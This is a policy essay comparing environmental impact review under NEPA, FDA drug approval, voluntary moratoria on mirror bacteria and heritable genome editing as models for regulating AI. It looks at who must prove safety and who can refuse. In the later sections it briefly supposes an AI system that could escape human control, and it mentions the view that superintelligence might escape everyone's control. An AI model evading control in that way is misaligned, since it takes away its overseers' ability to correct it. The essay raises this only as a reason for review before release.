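Congress also wanted officials to consider the environment before "internal momentum" had ruled out some of their options, according to a 1969 House report quoted in *NEPA Processes for National Environmental Policy* (2010). Ethics staff at technology companies face the same problem because they often see a product shortly before its launch.

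The no-action alternative can still become a formality. The agency states the project's purpose, and doing nothing almost never serves that purpose, so officials can dismiss it briefly. In 2023 Congress added this alternative to the statute and also required agencies to analyse the environmental harm of not going ahead. If a wind farm isn't built, for example, that harm might be pollution from a coal plant that keeps running.

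### A duty to study, with no duty to refuse

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the courts decided that the law requires agencies to consider environmental effects and tell the public that they have done so. It does not prohibit harmful projects, so an agency can find that a dam will destroy a fishery, publish the finding and approve the dam.

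Few projects get a full review. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 reviews of energy-related actions and found that agencies had exempted 91% of the actions from the two higher levels of study. Struthers, Arnold and colleagues found that the US Forest Service wrote full environmental impact statements for 1.9% of its 33,976 decisions between 2005 and 2018.

Full reviews often change a project but seldom stop it. Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, studied 108 impact statements. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of them and credited public comments for the change in 69. They chose a new preferred alternative in only 21 of 104 cases, and the new choice can still be another version of the same project.

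Older research from other countries has similar results. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reports that environmental assessment led to changes in about half to two-thirds of British projects, mostly "fine tuning". In a British study of 40 decisions, planning officers thought that only one would have had the opposite outcome without an assessment. In a survey of 14 jurisdictions, six reported no rejections and the other eight rejected between 1% and 20% of projects.

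These figures probably understate the effect, because a developer who expects a bad assessment may never apply. Cashmore and colleagues found some evidence of this deterrence but thought it would be extremely difficult to measure. Even formal refusals can be hard to find. The South African study *The contribution of EIA to decision making* obtained only 17 after a year of requests to provincial departments and consultants.

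So requiring a comparison with doing nothing does not by itself produce many refusals. But the history of NEPA does not support the crowding-out claim. Before the law, agencies did not routinely study environmental effects or explore alternatives, so the review made officials consider a question they had mostly not been asking.

### How the courts and the government narrowed the review

Much of NEPA's force came from lawsuits, because outsiders could ask a judge to send an inadequate review back to the agency. The Supreme Court weakened the threat of such lawsuits in 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the line after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). Environmental groups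 and a Colorado county sued, and an appeals court held that the Board's analysis was too narrow.

The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–0. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that judges must give agencies substantial deference, and that the Board could ignore the effects of related projects at either end of the supply chain because those projects would happen at other times and in other places. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that an approval can sometimes stay in force even when the review behind it was defective.

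The executive branch then removed many of the detailed rules. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the repeal of the government-wide regulations in January. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, the Interior Department rescinded over 80% of its own NEPA regulations a month later and moved its policies into a handbook. The statute still requires impact statements and the no-action alternative, but officials have fewer binding instructions for preparing them.

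A similar limit would exclude most of what matters about a general-purpose AI model. Its developer could assess the model without considering the hiring tools and fraud detectors that customers build with it, because those are other organisations' projects.

### What Selbst takes from environmental law

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) examined whether this kind of review could work for AI companies. In his account, impact assessments are meant to make developers consider social harms early enough to prevent them, and to record what developers decided and why, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

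Selbst expects companies to frustrate the first goal, because a regulator depends on information that only the developer has, and the developer wants to make money and avoid liability. He thinks assessments will improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want more than "mere compliance". The second goal is more achievable because regulators can learn something even from incomplete records.

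Open-ended questions can reveal more than multiple-choice ones. Selbst favours NEPA's open-ended requirement to consider all reasonable alternatives over the Canadian questionnaire, which was mostly multiple choice when he studied it. A form's designers can ask only about problems they already know, but developers who must explain in their own words why they chose a dataset may reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about. However, NEPA covers private projects only when they involve the federal government, and a company can usually build and sell AI without federal approval, so an equivalent for AI would need a new legal duty.

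Selbst also raises a political version of the crowding-out claim. Reformers may get "only one bite at the apple", so passing an assessment law could use up their chance to pass a stronger one. That did not happen in environmental law. Within four years of passing NEPA, a procedural law, Congress also passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, all of which impose substantive limits. Public concern about pollution was unusually strong then, so stronger laws might not follow an AI assessment law.

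### Making the maker prove it

Medicines regulators put the burden of proof on the company. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works. If the evidence is inadequate, the company cannot sell the drug, even if the FDA has not proved that it is harmful.

Testing in people usually has three phases. Phase I is mainly about safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023, which imply the following for 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I:

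| Stage | Success rate | Drugs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory approval | 92% | 67 |

Estimates of drug success rates vary with the method. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier analyses put the overall rate at about 10% and warns of bias in phase-by-phase methods. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports that success rates are holding steady and that 79 new substances reached patients in 2025.

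About 928 of the 1,000 drugs failed before the stage in the last row of the table, so the high approval rate there does not mean that the regulator approves almost anything. Many failed because their trials did not produce the evidence the regulator would want, though companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. The burden of proof therefore works largely by making companies abandon their own products. Under a similar rule for AI, HireVue would have to show that its scores predict job performance before selling its software, and Epic would have had to prove the accuracy of its sepsis tool before hospitals relied on it.

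Drug regulators seldom consider whether anybody needs a new drug. A company can get approval for a medicine that closely resembles several others. Norway was an exception. Its regulator could refuse a drug for which it saw no medical need, until it lost that power in 1994 when the country joined the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, insurers and public health services partly settle whether a drug is needed by deciding what to pay for, but they can't take a drug off the market.

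This omission matters less in medicine than it would in AI, because few people object to curing a disease. People would still disagree about the hypothetical benefits office's fraud model even after the office proved that it worked. A licensing agency for AI would settle that dispute only if the law required it to consider a system's purpose.

### Bacteria that nobody should make

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. None exists, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that one could be catastrophic because immune systems might not detect it, natural predators might not eat it, and a small release could spread irreversibly.

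A letter in *Science* raised the danger of mirror life in 1992 and a *Wired* article did so in 2010, according to Smith's *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop (2025). Scientists organised a collective response only in 2024. That December, 38 of them called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes. Some had previously worked towards making mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which made them hard to dismiss as uninformed outsiders.

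Funders and international bodies have since responded to the warning. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, as a step towards government action. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so.

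These are mostly recommendations and promises, and nobody has yet had to keep such a promise when breaking it would be easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that the organisms cannot be made yet and that some scientists think they are more than ten years away. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning believed that nobody was actively trying to make mirror bacteria, although Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. The scientists' request is also easier to accept because it is narrow. BBC Science Focus says individual mirror molecules may be useful as drugs, and researchers can study those without creating a living organism.

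### When somebody breaks the agreement

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited in a way he said would protect them from HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* reports that scientists universally condemned the experiment, that He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence, and that the episode led to calls for an international moratorium.

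The debate over whether to proceed continued after the breach. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, which they reaffirmed that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, put "lack of medical need" first among their reasons for waiting, ahead of safety. Drug approval usually leaves out medical need.

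Companies are now testing the agreement again. Undark (2026) names three start-ups reported to be considering embryo editing. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March. *Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, reports that another, Preventive, is looking at locations abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, because the FDA cannot review trials of embryo editing. Preventive's founder says the company is still doing preclinical research. Companies can therefore respond to a refusal in one country by moving the work to another.

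### Who must prove, who can refuse and who can object

| Field | When the question arises | What someone must show | Who can refuse | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | Before the agency commits | The agency has studied the effects | The agency, which may want the project | Affected people and groups, in court |
| US medicines | Before human trials and before sale | The drug is safe and works | An independent regulator | Mainly the company |
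| Mirror bacteria | Before anyone can make one | No agreed test | Funders and laboratories | Other scientists, by public argument |
| Heritable genome editing | Before a pregnancy | Safety, need and public support, under the proposed moratorium | Governments that have laws against it | Depends on the country |

The power to refuse best explains the different results. Environmental agencies and the FDA both require long studies, but only drug companies are denied permission to proceed if the results are bad. The FDA is also separate from the company that wants to sell the drug, whereas in environmental review a federal agency may be reviewing its own highway.

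Standing, the right to bring a case to court, is easier to establish in environmental law than in drug regulation. People who would live beside a project can challenge its environmental review. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court dismissed a case against the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it could not show that the FDA's decisions had injured them. People scored by an AI system often do not know that it exists, so a right to sue would help them only if someone were also required to tell them about the system.

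### Where AI differs

A drug company needs factories and a supply chain, which inspectors can visit. Anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost once the developer has published them, so a regulator cannot recall them. A review of the most dangerous models would therefore have to come before release at the latest. But a vendor that runs its hiring software on its own servers can switch it off for all its customers in a day, faster than a drug company could remove a drug from pharmacies.

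The uses of an AI system also change after release. Medicine has a similar problem, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed. In environmental law, agencies must supplement a review when they learn of important new information or change the project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*. Reviews of AI systems would need updating more often. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) compares impact statements with the documents AI developers write, and argues for updating records as the system changes.

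*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of new technologies, including AI, normally start with limited knowledge and revise their rules as they learn, but it treats extreme risks separately. Kalra and colleagues think this approach offers little protection against mirror life, because there would be few reliable warnings and it might already be too late to act after the first successful experiment. Similarly, a city can learn from a bad chatbot and replace it, but the developer of an AI system that could escape human control might not get a second attempt.

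Many developers can build the same thing, so refusing one may achieve little. A sales licence partly solves this, because every seller in the country needs one. In environmental law, an agency can avoid repetition by reviewing a whole programme once and then writing shorter "tiered" reviews for each site. A government could likewise decide once whether public bodies may predict benefit fraud from personal data, and then examine only the details of each city's model. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered statements took less time than standard ones, though they did not count the time spent on the original programme review. Agencies used programme or tiered reviews in only 161 of 1,326 cases involving low-carbon technologies.

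Restraint across countries is harder for AI than for mirror life. A country that released a mirror bacterium would endanger its own people too, so countries have little to gain by creating one first. Leading AI developers expect large commercial and military advantages from being ahead, and they already have paying customers. People who expect whoever builds superintelligence first to control it see a rival's progress as a reason to build it, while those who think it would escape everyone's control see it as similar to mirror life and reject that reasoning.

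### Delay and the advantage of large companies

Critics of prior review say it mostly wastes time. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *National Environmental Policy Act* claims that NEPA commonly adds five years or more of delay to projects that need a full impact statement, and that opponents have filed as many as 4,000 lawsuits since 1978. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a duty to study into a powerful way to block infrastructure projects.

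Scott Hudson cites several studies in replying that the delays are largely a misconception. Full statements are uncommon, and he argues that the analysis does not take unreasonably long. Zapatka and Landau add that financing, staffing and supply chains also delay projects, and that a lack of accessible data has kept researchers from identifying which parts of the review cause delay. Their 91% figure shows that most energy-related actions avoid a long study. It is less informative about the total effect of delay, because a few very large projects can matter more than thousands of small ones. Congress now limits agencies to two years for a full statement, or three for the most complex.

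Review may favour established companies, because a large company can spread the cost over more sales. A review that costs 2 million euros would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that earns 10 million, but a thousandth for one that earns 2 billion. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months longer than those that followed, which penalises pioneers of any size. But small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they could not afford the wait. Approval was faster where the regulator had published clear guidelines, so an AI regulator could reduce pioneers' disadvantage by stating in advance what evidence it will accept.
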